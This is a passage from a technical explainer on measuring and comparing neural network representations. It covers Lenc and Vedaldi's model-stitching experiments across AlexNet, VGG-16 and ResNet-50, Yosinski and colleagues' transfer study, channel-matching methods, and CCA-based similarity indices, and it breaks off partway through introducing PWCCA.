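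- Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA), an index of whether the same pairs of images have similar features before and after the transformation. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance if the true map only rotates, reflects or reorders the features. A score of 1 doesn't prove equivariance.

Lin and colleagues found the same trend in ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, as in AlexNet. For small rotations, shifts and rescalings, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose. Training on transformed images raised both scores in the deepest layers, equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) also found that data augmentation increases learned equivariance, as do smaller models and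 convolutional layers.

These measures also have limitations. Schlesinger and colleagues show that the *SEIS* score drops when a rotation mixes channels as well as moving features, and the second step of the transformation layer is meant to do this mixing. The Lie derivative measure requires an assumption about how the features should change. When that assumption was wrong in one test, the measure gave a provably equivariant network an error of 1.00 and an untrained network only 0.25. CKA can be low even when the features have changed predictably, if the change stretches or bends the feature space. None of these scores provides a map that could correct an upside-down photograph.

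According to *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026), a map from an input's features to those of the transformed input exists exactly when any two inputs with the same features still have the same features after the transformation. A network can discard information and still meet this condition, as long as the features of the transformed input don't depend on what was discarded. The condition fails if, for example, an input consists of two numbers, the network keeps only the first, and the transformation swaps them. The new feature is then the number the network discarded, which no map can compute from the old feature.

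Sun still uses Lenc and Vedaldi's linear map as a baseline, but a fitted map can't show why a correction fails. For example, at Conv5, AlexNet's error on upside-down photographs is still eight points too high after correction. The network may have discarded information by that layer that no map could restore, or it may have kept the information in a form that an affine map can't recover.

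## How did the first stitching test work, and what did it find?

To compare two networks, Lenc and Vedaldi kept the photographs unchanged and replaced AlexNet's early layers with those of another trained network. They called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs".

### Joining two frozen networks

Suppose the first network computes ψ(φ(x)) and the second computes ψ′(φ′(x)), with φ and φ′ standing for the layers before the cut. The hybrid keeps φ from the first network and ψ′ from the second, and computes

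ψ′(Eφ(x)),

which is also written ψ′ ∘ E ∘ φ. The first network is the bottom network, the second is the top network, and E is the stitching layer. The test has five steps:

1. Cut both networks at the same convolutional layer, right after its filters and before the ReLU.
2. Freeze every weight in φ and ψ′.
3. Insert a bank of linear filters between them.
4. Train only these filters, on labelled ImageNet photographs, to reduce the classification loss.
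5. Measure the hybrid's error on the ImageNet validation photographs and compare it with the error of the intact top network.

If the filters multiply the features by a matrix A and add a constant vector b, training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, ψ′(Aφ(xᵢ) + b)),

with yᵢ and ℓ again standing for the correct label and the classification loss. This is nearly the objective that trained the transformation layer, but the photograph is no longer flipped or rotated, and the layers on either side of the map now come from different networks.

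The test also doesn't need the step that moved features to new positions, because both networks receive the picture the same way up. The top-left corner of one grid already corresponds to that of the other. The grids in this experiment are the same size, but if they weren't, the features would need resampling.

The later layers must stay frozen. Otherwise, they could adapt to unfamiliar features, and a low error would be weak evidence that the original AlexNet could use those features. In the journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi say this is how their test differs from a 2014 study by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, who moved layers between networks and retrained parts of them.

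Lenc and Vedaldi didn't report how long the training took in the 2015 paper. For the later experiments in the journal version, they trained each stitch for seven epochs of 200,000 photographs at a constant learning rate of 0.01. They started from random weights and found that starting from a random reordering of the channels or from an exact copy made little difference.

AlexNet's own early layers, φ′, do not appear in the training objective, so a stitch can succeed without reproducing AlexNet's features. In the earlier two-channel example, network B outputs "cat" when its second feature exceeds its first by more than 3. Swapping and doubling A's features gives exactly the features that B computes. But another map also works:

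b₁ = 0
b₂ = 2a₁ − 2a₂

For the photograph with A-features (3, 1), this map produces (0, 4), whereas B's own features are (2, 6). The difference between the two features is 4 in both cases, and B's later part uses only that difference, so it gives the right output for this picture and every other. Lenc and Vedaldi describe the aim as finding an E for which φ′ ≈ Eφ, but they report only classification error for the hybrids. Their results therefore show how well AlexNet's later layers can use the stitched features, but not how closely those features resemble AlexNet's own.

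### How big was the stitching layer?

The smallest filter bank that can mix all the channels consists of 1-by-1 filters, each of which computes a weighted sum of all the channels at a single position. Between two layers with 384 channels, the bank needs 384 filters with 384 weights each, or 147,456 weights, plus 384 constants. That is about 0.25% of the size of AlexNet, which has about 60 million weights.

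Most later work uses 1-by-1 stitching layers in convolutional networks, an idea that Csiszárik and colleagues credit to Lenc and Vedaldi. But the 2015 paper describes the layer only as "a bank of linear filters" and doesn't give a filter size. The same phrase appears in Lenc's thesis and in the journal version, which also calls the map a "simple linear projection".

The thesis also compares the stitching layer to the transformation layer, whose filters cover an m-by-m block of positions, so the stitching filters may have been larger than 1-by-1. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) uses 1-by-1 filters, following papers from 2021 and 2023 rather than the original one. The three original texts don't settle whether the first stitch was 1-by-1, though that is a natural reading because the features don't have to change position.

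These are the numbers of weights for two possible filter sizes, without the constants:

| Cut at | Channels | 1 × 1 filters | 3 × 3 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 96 | 9,216 | 82,944 |
| Conv2 | 256 | 65,536 | 589,824 |
| Conv3 | 384 | 147,456 | 1,327,104 |
| Conv4 | 384 | 147,456 | 1,327,104 |
| Conv5 | 256 | 65,536 | 589,824 |

Even the largest of these is only about 2% of AlexNet, but the filter size also matters. A 1-by-1 stitch can be folded into the bottom network's last filter bank without enlarging its filters. A 3-by-3 stitch after a bank of 3-by-3 filters is equivalent to a bank of 5-by-5 filters. Each feature could then draw on a larger part of the image than it does in either original network, which might account for some of the hybrid's accuracy.

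### Three bottom networks

AlexNet was the top network in every hybrid. Lenc and Vedaldi took the early layers from three networks with almost the same design but different weights:

- The ImageNet network, which they call Caffe after the software library it came with, learned from the same 2012 ImageNet photographs as AlexNet. It applies pooling and normalisation in a different order. Its own top-1 error is 42.6%, the same as AlexNet's.
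- The Places network learned from MIT Places, a collection of photographs labelled by the type of scene rather than by the object they show.
- The mixture network learned from both collections.

For each of them, Lenc and Vedaldi cut at each of the five convolutional layers and trained a separate stitch, giving 15 hybrids. The table shows their top-1 errors on the ImageNet validation photographs, in per cent, with top-5 errors in parentheses. The intact AlexNet's errors are 43 (20).

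| Cut at | ImageNet network | Places network | Mixture network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43 (20) | 43 (20) | 43 (20) |
| Conv2 | 46 (22) | 47 (23) | 46 (22) |
| Conv3 | 46 (22) | 50 (25) | 47 (23) |
| Conv4 | 46 (22) | 54 (29) | 49 (24) |
| Conv5 | 50 (25) | 65 (39) | 52 (27) |

Without a learned map, the top-1 error was above 99%, close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing. In this case E is the identity, so each channel of the bottom network replaces the AlexNet channel with the same number. The error was this high even for the ImageNet network, which has the same accuracy as AlexNet and was trained on the same photographs. This shows that AlexNet's later layers can't use arbitrary features, and that the channels of separately trained networks don't line up by themselves.

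With the learned map, replacing AlexNet's first four layers with the ImageNet network's raises the error by only three percentage points. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) call this increase the stitching penalty in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, meaning the stitched network's error minus that of the intact top network. At Conv5, the penalty is 7 points for the ImageNet network, 9 for the mixture network and 22 for the Places network.

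A penalty of three points is too large to be explained by the choice of validation photographs, because with 50,000 photographs the standard error of a measured error rate near 46% is only about 0.2 points. But the penalty could come from imperfect training of the stitch rather than from a difference between the networks. When Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network to itself in their 2018 experiments, the error rose by as much as three points, although copying every channel would have added no error. The ImageNet network's penalties at Conv2, Conv3 and Conv4 are about this size, so they are poor evidence that its representations differ from AlexNet's.

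### Are early layers generic and late layers task-specific?

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that Conv1 and Conv2 are "generic image codes", whereas Conv5 is specific to the task. The Places column seems to support this, since the penalty grows from nothing at Conv1 to 22 points at Conv5. But the rise alone doesn't show that Conv5 is task-specific, because stitching could become harder with depth for other reasons. The ImageNet network's penalty also rises, to 7 points, even though it was trained for the same task as AlexNet.

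A better test is to subtract the ImageNet network's error from the Places network's error at the same cut. Both hybrids have the same later layers and a stitch of the same size, so the difference mainly reflects what the bottom networks learned. From Conv1 to Conv5, the differences are 0, 1, 4, 8 and 15 points. The effect of training on scenes therefore grows steadily with depth, but it accounts for only about two thirds of the Places network's penalty at Conv5.

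The mixture network fits this pattern. At Conv5, its error is only 2 points higher than the ImageNet network's, so adding ImageNet photographs to the training set removes most of the 15-point gap between the Places and ImageNet networks. Chance differences between training runs may still have influenced the results, because there was only one bottom network of each kind. The fitting of the stitches seems reliable, though. Lenc repeated the experiment for his thesis, training each stitch three times, and found average Conv5 errors of 47.5% for the ImageNet network, 50.6% for the mixture network and 61.4% for the Places network, which leaves a gap of 14 points between Places and ImageNet.

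It's less clear that the gap comes from the *task*, because Places differs from ImageNet in its photographs as well as its labels. A network that has seen few dogs may lack features for telling ImageNet's many breeds apart, whatever labels it was trained on. Separating the two explanations would require training two networks on the same photographs with different labels. The mixture network can't separate them because it was trained on both ImageNet's photographs and its labels.

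The test also does not show what went wrong at Conv5. As with the upside-down photographs, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that an affine map cannot recover. Training new later layers on the frozen Places features would help to distinguish these cases. If the new layers reached an error of about 50%, the information would have to be there, and the stitch would have failed to recover it. If their error also stayed near 65%, the information would more likely be missing, though this result would not prove it.

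The claim that early layers are "generic" has a different weakness, because a low penalty at Conv1 could have two explanations. Networks trained on objects and networks trained on scenes may learn much the same early features, or AlexNet's later layers may be able to work with almost any reasonable set of early features once a trained stitch adapts them.

The second possibility is serious because the features at Conv1 are so simple. The cut comes before the first ReLU, so each feature is just a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. An AlexNet filter at this layer covers an 11-by-11 patch in three colours, so it has 363 weights. A 1-by-1 stitch builds new filters by adding multiples of the bottom network's 96 filters. If every AlexNet filter is such a sum, the stitch can reproduce AlexNet's first layer exactly, even if no filter in one network looks like any filter in the other.

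A perfect result at Conv1 thus requires only that the two filter banks can build roughly the same set of filters, or at least the ones that matter for classification. This may be fairly easy to satisfy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so fairly few patterns account for most of the variation within a patch. Even random filters might capture much of that variation.

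Lenc and Vedaldi compared their worst result, the 65% error, with random guessing and concluded that all the features are "compatible to an extent". Random guessing is too low a baseline, because a trained stitch might extract something useful from untrained features too. Lenc and Vedaldi didn't test an untrained bottom network, which would have shown how much of the success depends on learned features. Bansal and colleagues later ran this control on other networks and found a high penalty, particularly at later layers.

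### Only one direction

Lenc and Vedaldi wrote in 2015 that the first several layers are "interchangeable, and hence equivalent, in different architectures". Their experiment doesn't fully support this claim. The networks were all close relatives of AlexNet, so the results don't show that stitching works between substantially different designs. Lenc and Vedaldi also never put AlexNet's early layers underneath the later layers of the other networks, which a test of interchangeability would require.

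Part of the reason is that their 2015 definition of equivalence didn't require a map back. The experiment therefore tests only whether the other networks' representations can be mapped to AlexNet's.

The omission matters most for the mixture network. It was trained to recognise scenes as well as objects, so its features may contain everything AlexNet's later layers need and more. The stitch can filter out the surplus, and AlexNet's later layers can ignore it. But if the mixture network's later layers depend on scene information that AlexNet's early layers have discarded, no stitch in the opposite direction could supply it.

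## Can one layer stand in for another when the reverse fails?

In the journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi replace their one-way 2015 definition of equivalence with two relations. A representation φ covers φ′ if there is a map from φ to φ′, and the two are equivalent only if each covers the other.

Covering is reflexive, because E can leave a representation's features unchanged. It is also transitive, because an affine map from φ to φ′ followed by one from φ′ to φ″ gives an affine map from φ to φ″, although the approximation errors can add up.

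Covering is not symmetric. Network A from the earlier example has features a₁ and a₂. If network C computes only c = a₁ − a₂, then A covers C, because subtraction is an affine map. But C doesn't cover A, because photographs with A-features (3, 1) and (5, 3) both give c = 2, and any map from c would return the same pair for both.

Covering is a pre-order, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive. It is not a partial order, because two different representations can cover each other, as A and B do even though B's features are A's swapped and doubled.

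The stitching test is looser than this definition, because a stitch doesn't have to reproduce the features it replaces. If the stitch turns c into the pair (c, 0), A's later part labels every picture correctly, so C does cover A when judged by classification error.

### Resizing the features

In the 2018 experiments, Lenc and Vedaldi cut networks after both convolutional and pooling layers, and joined layers at different depths. They trained each stitch for seven epochs of 200,000 photographs each. The total of 1.4 million is slightly more than one pass through ImageNet's training set.

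Layers at different depths often have grids of different sizes, so the stitch has to resize the features. Lenc and Vedaldi enlarged grids by bilinear interpolation, which fills the new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours. They shrank grids by keeping the feature nearest to each new position and discarding the rest. Shrinking a 27 × 27 grid to 13 × 13 this way keeps 169 of its 729 positions.

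They trained each stitch within the AlexNet family three times and averaged the errors. For stitches between different architectures, they give a single figure per pair.

### Stitching a network to itself

The first experiment used only the ImageNet network from the 2015 comparison, whose own top-1 error is 42.5%. Lenc and Vedaldi joined each of its layers to every other. These are some of the average errors from Lenc's thesis, in per cent. Rows give the layer where the early part stops, and columns give the layer whose features the stitch replaces.

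| Early part ends at | Conv1 | Conv2 | Conv3 | Conv4 | Conv5 | Pool5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43.0 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| Conv2 | 54.0 | 45.9 | 70.5 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 95.7 |
| Conv3 | 51.6 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 76.3 |
| Conv4 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| Conv5 | 58.2 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 59.2 |
| Pool5 | 67.3 | 53.1 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 43.3 |

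On the diagonal, the stitch joins a layer to itself, so any added error comes from training. This error ranges from 0.5 points at Conv1 to 3.4 at Conv2. Lenc and Vedaldi treat it as an estimate of how much error the optimisation introduces, and connect it with "fragile co-adaptation", Yosinski and colleagues' term for the difficulty of relearning one layer when its neighbours have adapted to it.

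Small differences between stitches don't give a reliable ranking. Pool5 replaces Conv5 slightly better (45.0%) than Conv5 replaces itself (45.4%), and the three runs varied too little to explain the gap. Balogh and Jelasity later found many such cases in ResNet-18. When they ranked its layers by task-loss matching, a layer's best match was itself only 64% of the time.

Below the diagonal, the photograph passes through some layers twice. In the hybrid that replaces Conv2 with Conv5, for example, the stitch converts the network's Conv5 features into substitute Conv2 features, which then go through Conv3, Conv4 and Conv5 again. The error is 47.7%, only about two points higher than when Conv2 is stitched to itself. Accuracy falls further when deep features replace Conv1. When Lenc and Vedaldi tried to convert features back into input pixels, the error stayed above 94%.

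The results are much worse above the diagonal, where the hybrid skips layers. Replacing Conv5 with Conv2 gives an error of 79.2%. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that a network's deep layers cover its early layers, but not the reverse.

They also write that covering captures the idea that φ contains at least as much information as φ′. Taken literally, that cannot explain this result, because the network computes Conv5 from Conv2, so Conv5 cannot contain anything about the photograph that Conv2 lacks. The layers in between map Conv2 to Conv5, but that map isn't affine, so an affine stitch that skips those layers fails because it can't do their processing.

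Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that a stitch from a deep layer back to an early one learns to "undo" several layers, but it may not need to. Like network C, a deep layer can discard most of what an early layer contains and still supply what determines the label. Pool5 has 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 features and Conv2 has 186,624, so an affine map from Pool5 can produce only a small part of the possible variation at Conv2. The hybrid still classifies 47% of the photographs correctly. Later researchers doubted what stitching measures because it could succeed between such distant layers.

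### Does shrinking the grid explain the asymmetry?

Skipping layers often means shrinking the feature grid, which discards features before the learned filters can use them. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute part of the drop in accuracy to this.

Pool2, Conv3, Conv4 and Conv5 all have 13 × 13 grids, so they can be compared without resizing. The asymmetry remains, although skipping layers raises the error less here than elsewhere. Replacing Conv5 with Pool2, which skips layers, gives an error of 60.8%, while replacing Pool2 with Conv5, which repeats them, gives 45.5%. For Conv3 and Conv5, the corresponding errors are 56.0% and 45.7%.

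Replacing Conv4 with Conv5 is an exception in this group. It should be easy, but the average error across the three runs is 53.9%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Two runs near 45% and one above 70% would produce those figures, so one run probably went wrong.

The amount of shrinking also predicts the error poorly. Among stitches that roughly halve the grid's width, errors range from 53.7% (Conv2 replacing Pool2) to 96.7% (Pool1 replacing Conv4).

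In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched all pairs among 16 small ResNets, each with 10 to 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 images. They shrank grids with learned filters that use every position. A layer could replace layers at the same or an earlier relative depth, but not later ones. The one-way pattern therefore doesn't depend on discarding positions, though shrinking the grid can still lose information.

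Enlarging a grid, by contrast, loses nothing but adds no detail. Csiszárik and colleagues considered it "questionable" for this reason, and in one of their checks they stitched only from earlier, larger layers to later, smaller ones, the direction that had worked badly in 2018.

### Repeating the comparison across training data

In the second experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi repeated their 2015 stitches into AlexNet and added two of its fully connected layers, FC6 and FC7. The table gives the average errors in per cent, next to those from stitching the ImageNet network to itself.

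| Cut at | ImageNet network to itself | ImageNet network into AlexNet | Mixture network into AlexNet | Places network into AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| Conv2 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Conv3 | 44.6 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |
| Conv4 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 48.7 | 53.5 |
| Conv5 | 45.4 | 47.5 | 50.6 | 61.4 |
| FC6 | – | 49.5 | 54.8 | 67.4 |
| FC7 | – | 47.3 | 56.2 | 75.4 |

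Self-stitching is a better baseline than AlexNet's own error because it includes the error introduced by training a stitch. The baseline is still approximate here because the self-stitched hybrids use the ImageNet network's later layers instead of AlexNet's. Compared with this baseline, the ImageNet network adds only 0.5 to 2.1 points of error at the convolutional layers.

The Places network does about as well as self-stitching at Conv1 and Conv2, but its error is 16 points higher than self-stitching's at Conv5. Its error exceeds the ImageNet network's by 14 points at Conv5 and by 28 at FC7, a fully connected layer, while the ImageNet network's error is no higher at FC7 than at Conv5. This strengthens the case that the deepest features depend on the training data or task, and that stitching doesn't simply get harder with depth.

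### Crossing architectures

The third experiment joined networks of different designs, all trained on ImageNet. The table shows the best result for each combination.

| Early layers from | Later layers from | Own error of the network supplying the later layers | Lowest error of any hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | AlexNet | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| AlexNet | VGG-16 | 28.5% | 41.7% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 28.5% | 31.4% |
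| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 24.6% | above 90% |

The best hybrid of VGG-16 and AlexNet combines all of VGG-16's convolutional layers with AlexNet's three fully connected layers. Its stitching penalty is −7.6 points. If the stitch had reproduced AlexNet's Pool5 features exactly, the error would have been 42.5%, so the stitch must pass on useful information that those features lack. Lenc and Vedaldi see this as a sign of how much of VGG-16's power is in its convolutional layers.

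VGG-16's last pooling layer can also replace AlexNet's Conv2, with an error of 39.9%, even though the features then go through three more of AlexNet's convolutional layers. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that those layers use 3-by-3 filters, as VGG-16 does. Earlier VGG-16 layers work much worse. The third pooling layer, for example, gives an error of 95.9% when it replaces AlexNet's Conv3.

In the opposite direction, AlexNet's layers can only partly stand in for VGG-16's. The best hybrid replaces VGG-16's second convolutional layer with AlexNet's Conv1. Its error is 41.7%, 13 points above VGG-16's. Deep AlexNet layers can't replace early VGG-16 layers. Using Conv5 in the same place gives an error of 96.3%, which Lenc and Vedaldi suggest may be due to the restricted form of the map.

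The error of 41.7% also contradicts the paper's description of AlexNet's 42.5% as the "theoretical upper bound of achievable performance". AlexNet's error is not such a bound, because it measures how well AlexNet's own later layers use the Conv1 features, and VGG-16's later layers might use them better.

The journal version lists as a key finding that ResNet-50 layers cover VGG-16 layers well, but its results section says that they fail to do so in most cases. The full results in the thesis support the second statement. Only six of the 50 hybrids come within ten points of VGG-16's own error, and all six use features from ResNet-50's last two blocks.

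### Is spatial resolution the main factor?

Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that a layer's spatial resolution predicts its compatibility better than its depth does. As evidence, they note that ResNet-50's last block covers VGG-16's last pooling layer, and both have a 7 × 7 grid. They infer that ResNet-50's final layers resemble VGG-16's top convolutional layers more than its fully connected ones. But their table has no stitches into the fully connected layers, so it can't support that comparison.

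Resolution clearly has some influence. The error is 96.2% when ResNet-50's last block replaces VGG-16's second convolutional layer, which has a 224 × 224 grid. But these two layers also differ greatly in depth, because grids shrink as networks get deeper.

Pairs with similar grids but different depths are more informative. AlexNet's Conv1 has a 55 × 55 grid, almost the same as the 56 × 56 grid of VGG-16's seventh convolutional layer, but replacing that layer with Conv1 gives an error of 73.9%. The error is only 41.7% when Conv1 replaces VGG-16's second convolutional layer, even though its grid has to be enlarged fourfold in each direction.

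For seven of the eight AlexNet layers in the experiment, the best place to insert the layer in VGG-16 has a grid two to four times as wide as the layer's own, even though a closer match is available. Likewise, for seven of the eight AlexNet layers that VGG-16 can replace, the best substitute has a grid only a quarter to a half as wide. Enlarging the grid is thus often better than matching it, perhaps because it lets a hybrid use deeper features and then process them further.

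VGG-16's failure to cover ResNet-50 is even harder to explain by resolution. VGG-16 has a grid of the same size for each of ResNet-50's grids, from 112 × 112 down to 7 × 7, yet the error never fell below 90%.

### Missing residual connections or failed training?

To explain this failure, Lenc and Vedaldi hypothesize that VGG-16's features are incompatible because the network lacks residual connections, which add a block's input to its output in ResNet-50.

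McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, provide some evidence against this. They fitted linear maps between the final features of ten ImageNet networks, using direct matching and no labels. Features from Inception-v1, which has no residual connections, achieved 68.5% accuracy with the classifier of a 152-layer ResNet, compared with 71.1% with their own classifier. But they did not test VGG-16, and the final layer is an easy place to stitch because only a linear classifier follows it. They show that a suitable map can be calculated from the two classifiers' weights alone.

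The same point is a problem for the residual hypothesis. Only average pooling and a linear classifier follow ResNet-50's last block, so a stitch at this cut can do about as well as a new linear classifier trained on VGG-16's averaged features. The cut has no residual blocks above it that could be incompatible with those features, and AlexNet's later layers reach an error of only 34.9% with VGG-16's features. Lenc and Vedaldi don't list the cuts they tried, but they say the error stayed above 90% in all cases. If those cases included this cut, the most likely cause of the high error there is that training failed to find a good map.

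Other results also look like failed training. When VGG-16's last convolutional layer replaces AlexNet's Pool5, the error is 99.9%, the same as random guessing. VGG-16's fourth pooling layer is shallower and needs exactly the same resizing, but its error is 72.4%. VGG-16's last convolutional layer very likely has some features that AlexNet can use, since even an untrained network's features gave up to 5.5% accuracy through a linear map in McNeely-White and colleagues' experiment.

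The training method may be partly responsible. Lenc and Vedaldi used a constant learning rate of 0.01, whereas Bansal and colleagues later started at 0.001 and reduced it during training. Bansal and colleagues also added batch normalisation, which standardises the scale of each channel, before and after the stitching filters. They say this makes a good stitch easier to find without letting it represent any additional maps. Nobody has shown that these changes would make the VGG-16 and ResNet-50 hybrids work, but the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that the design and placement of the stitching layer affect how similar two networks appear.

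McNeely-White and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that training on labels makes the hybrid in some sense a new network, so the trained stitch may account for too much of a success. Balogh and Jelasity share some of this concern, but consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are *not* similar. This works only if training finds a working map whenever one exists. Training in the 2018 experiments doesn't do this consistently, so their failures are weak evidence that one layer doesn't cover another.

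## How else were networks compared between 2014 and 2020?

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues also cut trained networks apart and reused their early layers, but they trained new later layers from scratch instead of fitting a small map to existing ones. Other researchers left the networks whole and compared their activations, at first one channel at a time and later with a single score for a whole layer. Results on how similar two networks are varied widely between these methods, largely because the methods differ in what counts as a difference.

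### Copying early layers and retraining the rest

Yosinski and colleagues wanted to measure how general each layer's features are, meaning how well they serve a different task. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs, and trained an eight-layer AlexNet-type network on each group. For every depth n from 1 to 7, they then built new networks for task B:

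- A transfer network takes its first n layers from network A and keeps them frozen. The layers above start from random weights and train on B.
- A control network works the same way, but its first n layers come from network B itself.
- A fine-tuned version of each lets the copied layers train too.

The control should match the original network B (37.5% top-1 error), because its new upper layers train on the same photographs as the layers they replace, and good weights for them exist. It did match with one or two copied layers. It did worse with three to five, especially four or five, and almost recovered with six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers trained together adapt to each other in ways that the upper layers can't rediscover alone. Training the copied layers as well prevented the drop.

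The transfer networks also lost almost no accuracy when one or two layers were copied, but they lost more when further layers were copied. Yosinski and colleagues attribute most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 to broken co-adaptation, because the control loses accuracy there too. They attribute most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 to features that have specialised in A's classes.

When seven layers were copied and only the final classifier was new, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points. It fell by 25 points when the split separated 551 mostly man-made classes from 449 natural ones. This agrees with the stitching results for the Places network, whose late features were also much less useful for an unfamiliar task.

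Yosinski and colleagues also tested networks whose early layers had random, untrained weights, a control that the 2015 stitching experiment lacked. Accuracy was near chance once three or more layers were random. Training failed to converge with three random layers, so they caution that other settings might work better.

Retraining tests whether new later layers can learn to use the copied features, while stitching tests whether a particular set of trained, frozen layers can use them after an affine correction. For example, in the earlier network with features a₁ and a₂ + a₁², new layers could learn to subtract the square, but an affine stitch couldn't. Retraining can also fail where stitching would succeed, because it discards the co-adapted upper layers that stitching keeps.

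For this reason, fragile co-adaptation may not explain the errors that Lenc and Vedaldi found when they stitched a network to itself. The pattern across layers also differs, since their largest error on this test was at Conv2, a depth at which Yosinski and colleagues' control lost no accuracy.

### Matching one channel at a time

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether two networks contain the same channels in a different order. They trained four AlexNet-type networks that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each layer, they used the ImageNet validation photographs to compute the correlation between every channel in one network and every channel in another. Correlation doesn't depend on a channel's scale.

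Li and colleagues paired the channels of two networks in two ways. The first matched each channel with its most correlated partner, even if several channels shared that partner. The second used each partner only once and maximised the total correlation. When the two methods gave a channel different partners, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with it. They suggest that networks may divide the same work among different numbers of channels. If one network uses six channels for faces and another uses five, one-to-one pairing has to match one of the six with an unrelated channel.

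Many channels had no good partner, so Li and colleagues also tried to predict each channel from several channels of the other network. They used a layer of 1-by-1 filters, which they compare to Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching layer, but they trained it by direct matching and never ran the second network's later layers. They added an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights to zero.

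| Layer | Channels with no partner above 0.5 correlation | Prediction error, no penalty | Lowest error with a penalty | Error with the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| Conv2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| Conv3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| Conv4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| Conv5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

With a moderate penalty, the map needed an average of only 4.7 channels to predict each Conv1 channel and 2.5 to predict each Conv2 channel. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers contain both channels that reappear individually in other networks and small groups of channels that reappear only as groups.

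They didn't pursue Conv3 to Conv5, because the maps predicted those layers poorly even without a penalty, "for reasons we do not yet fully understand". Either the networks had learned different features or the training had found a bad map. Their results partly support the second explanation. Removing the penalty can't worsen the best possible fit, because any map that can be learned with a penalty is also possible without one. Yet at Conv5, the strongest penalty, which should leave very few useful weights, gave a lower error than no penalty. Overfitting could have the same effect, but it seems less likely with so few weights and so many image positions to learn from.

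A channel without a partner may also matter little for classification. At Conv4, 92% of channels lacked a good partner, but when Lenc and Vedaldi stitched two similar networks at that depth, accuracy fell by only three percentage points.

### Matching groups of channels

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of channels in one network that match groups in another. They represented each channel as a vector z of its activations on all the test inputs. Two groups match if, for every channel in either group, some weighted sum of the channels in the other group lies within ε times the length of z, where ε is a tolerance the researcher chooses. By this standard, the earlier pair a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ matches the pair a₁ and a₂ exactly.

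To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the channels in both layers. It removes any channel that the other layer's remaining channels can't express within the tolerance, and repeats until nothing changes. The similarity score is the share of channels that remain.

Wang and colleagues applied this to VGG and ResNet networks, training five copies from different random starts for each experiment. The score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. Scores were higher near the input, where filters have few weights and so can differ less. They were sometimes higher near the output too, where two accurate networks must largely agree on the answer.

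This test is strict because it gives a channel that hardly affects classification the same weight as one that strongly affects it, and because removing one channel can leave others without the channels they need for a match. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had really learned different representations or whether their measure was poor.

### Canonical correlation analysis

A similarity index reduces the comparison of two networks to one number. A researcher runs the same n images through both networks and records the activations of one layer from each. This gives two tables, X (n × p₁) and Y (n × p₂), with one row for each image and one column for each feature. The researcher then centres the tables by subtracting each column's mean.

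Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method, finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The similarity index is either the mean of the resulting correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … or the mean of their squares.

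Since CCA searches over all weighted sums, multiplying either table by an invertible matrix doesn't change the result. CCA resembles an affine stitch in this respect, because the stitch could learn to undo the multiplication.

A plain average, however, treats every direction as equally important. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, found that directions differ greatly in importance. In one fully connected layer with 512 units, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. They also give an example that compares a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional ones. Both larger layers contain the same 50 directions, but the other 150 are noise in one and useful features in the other. CCA gives the same correlations in both cases.

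Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first finds the directions along which each layer's activations vary most and keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. It then applies canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the activations along those directions and averages the correlations.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argue that the average still underestimates similarity. During training, they found, many of the directions kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that the network didn't need them. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore replaces the mean with a weighted mean:

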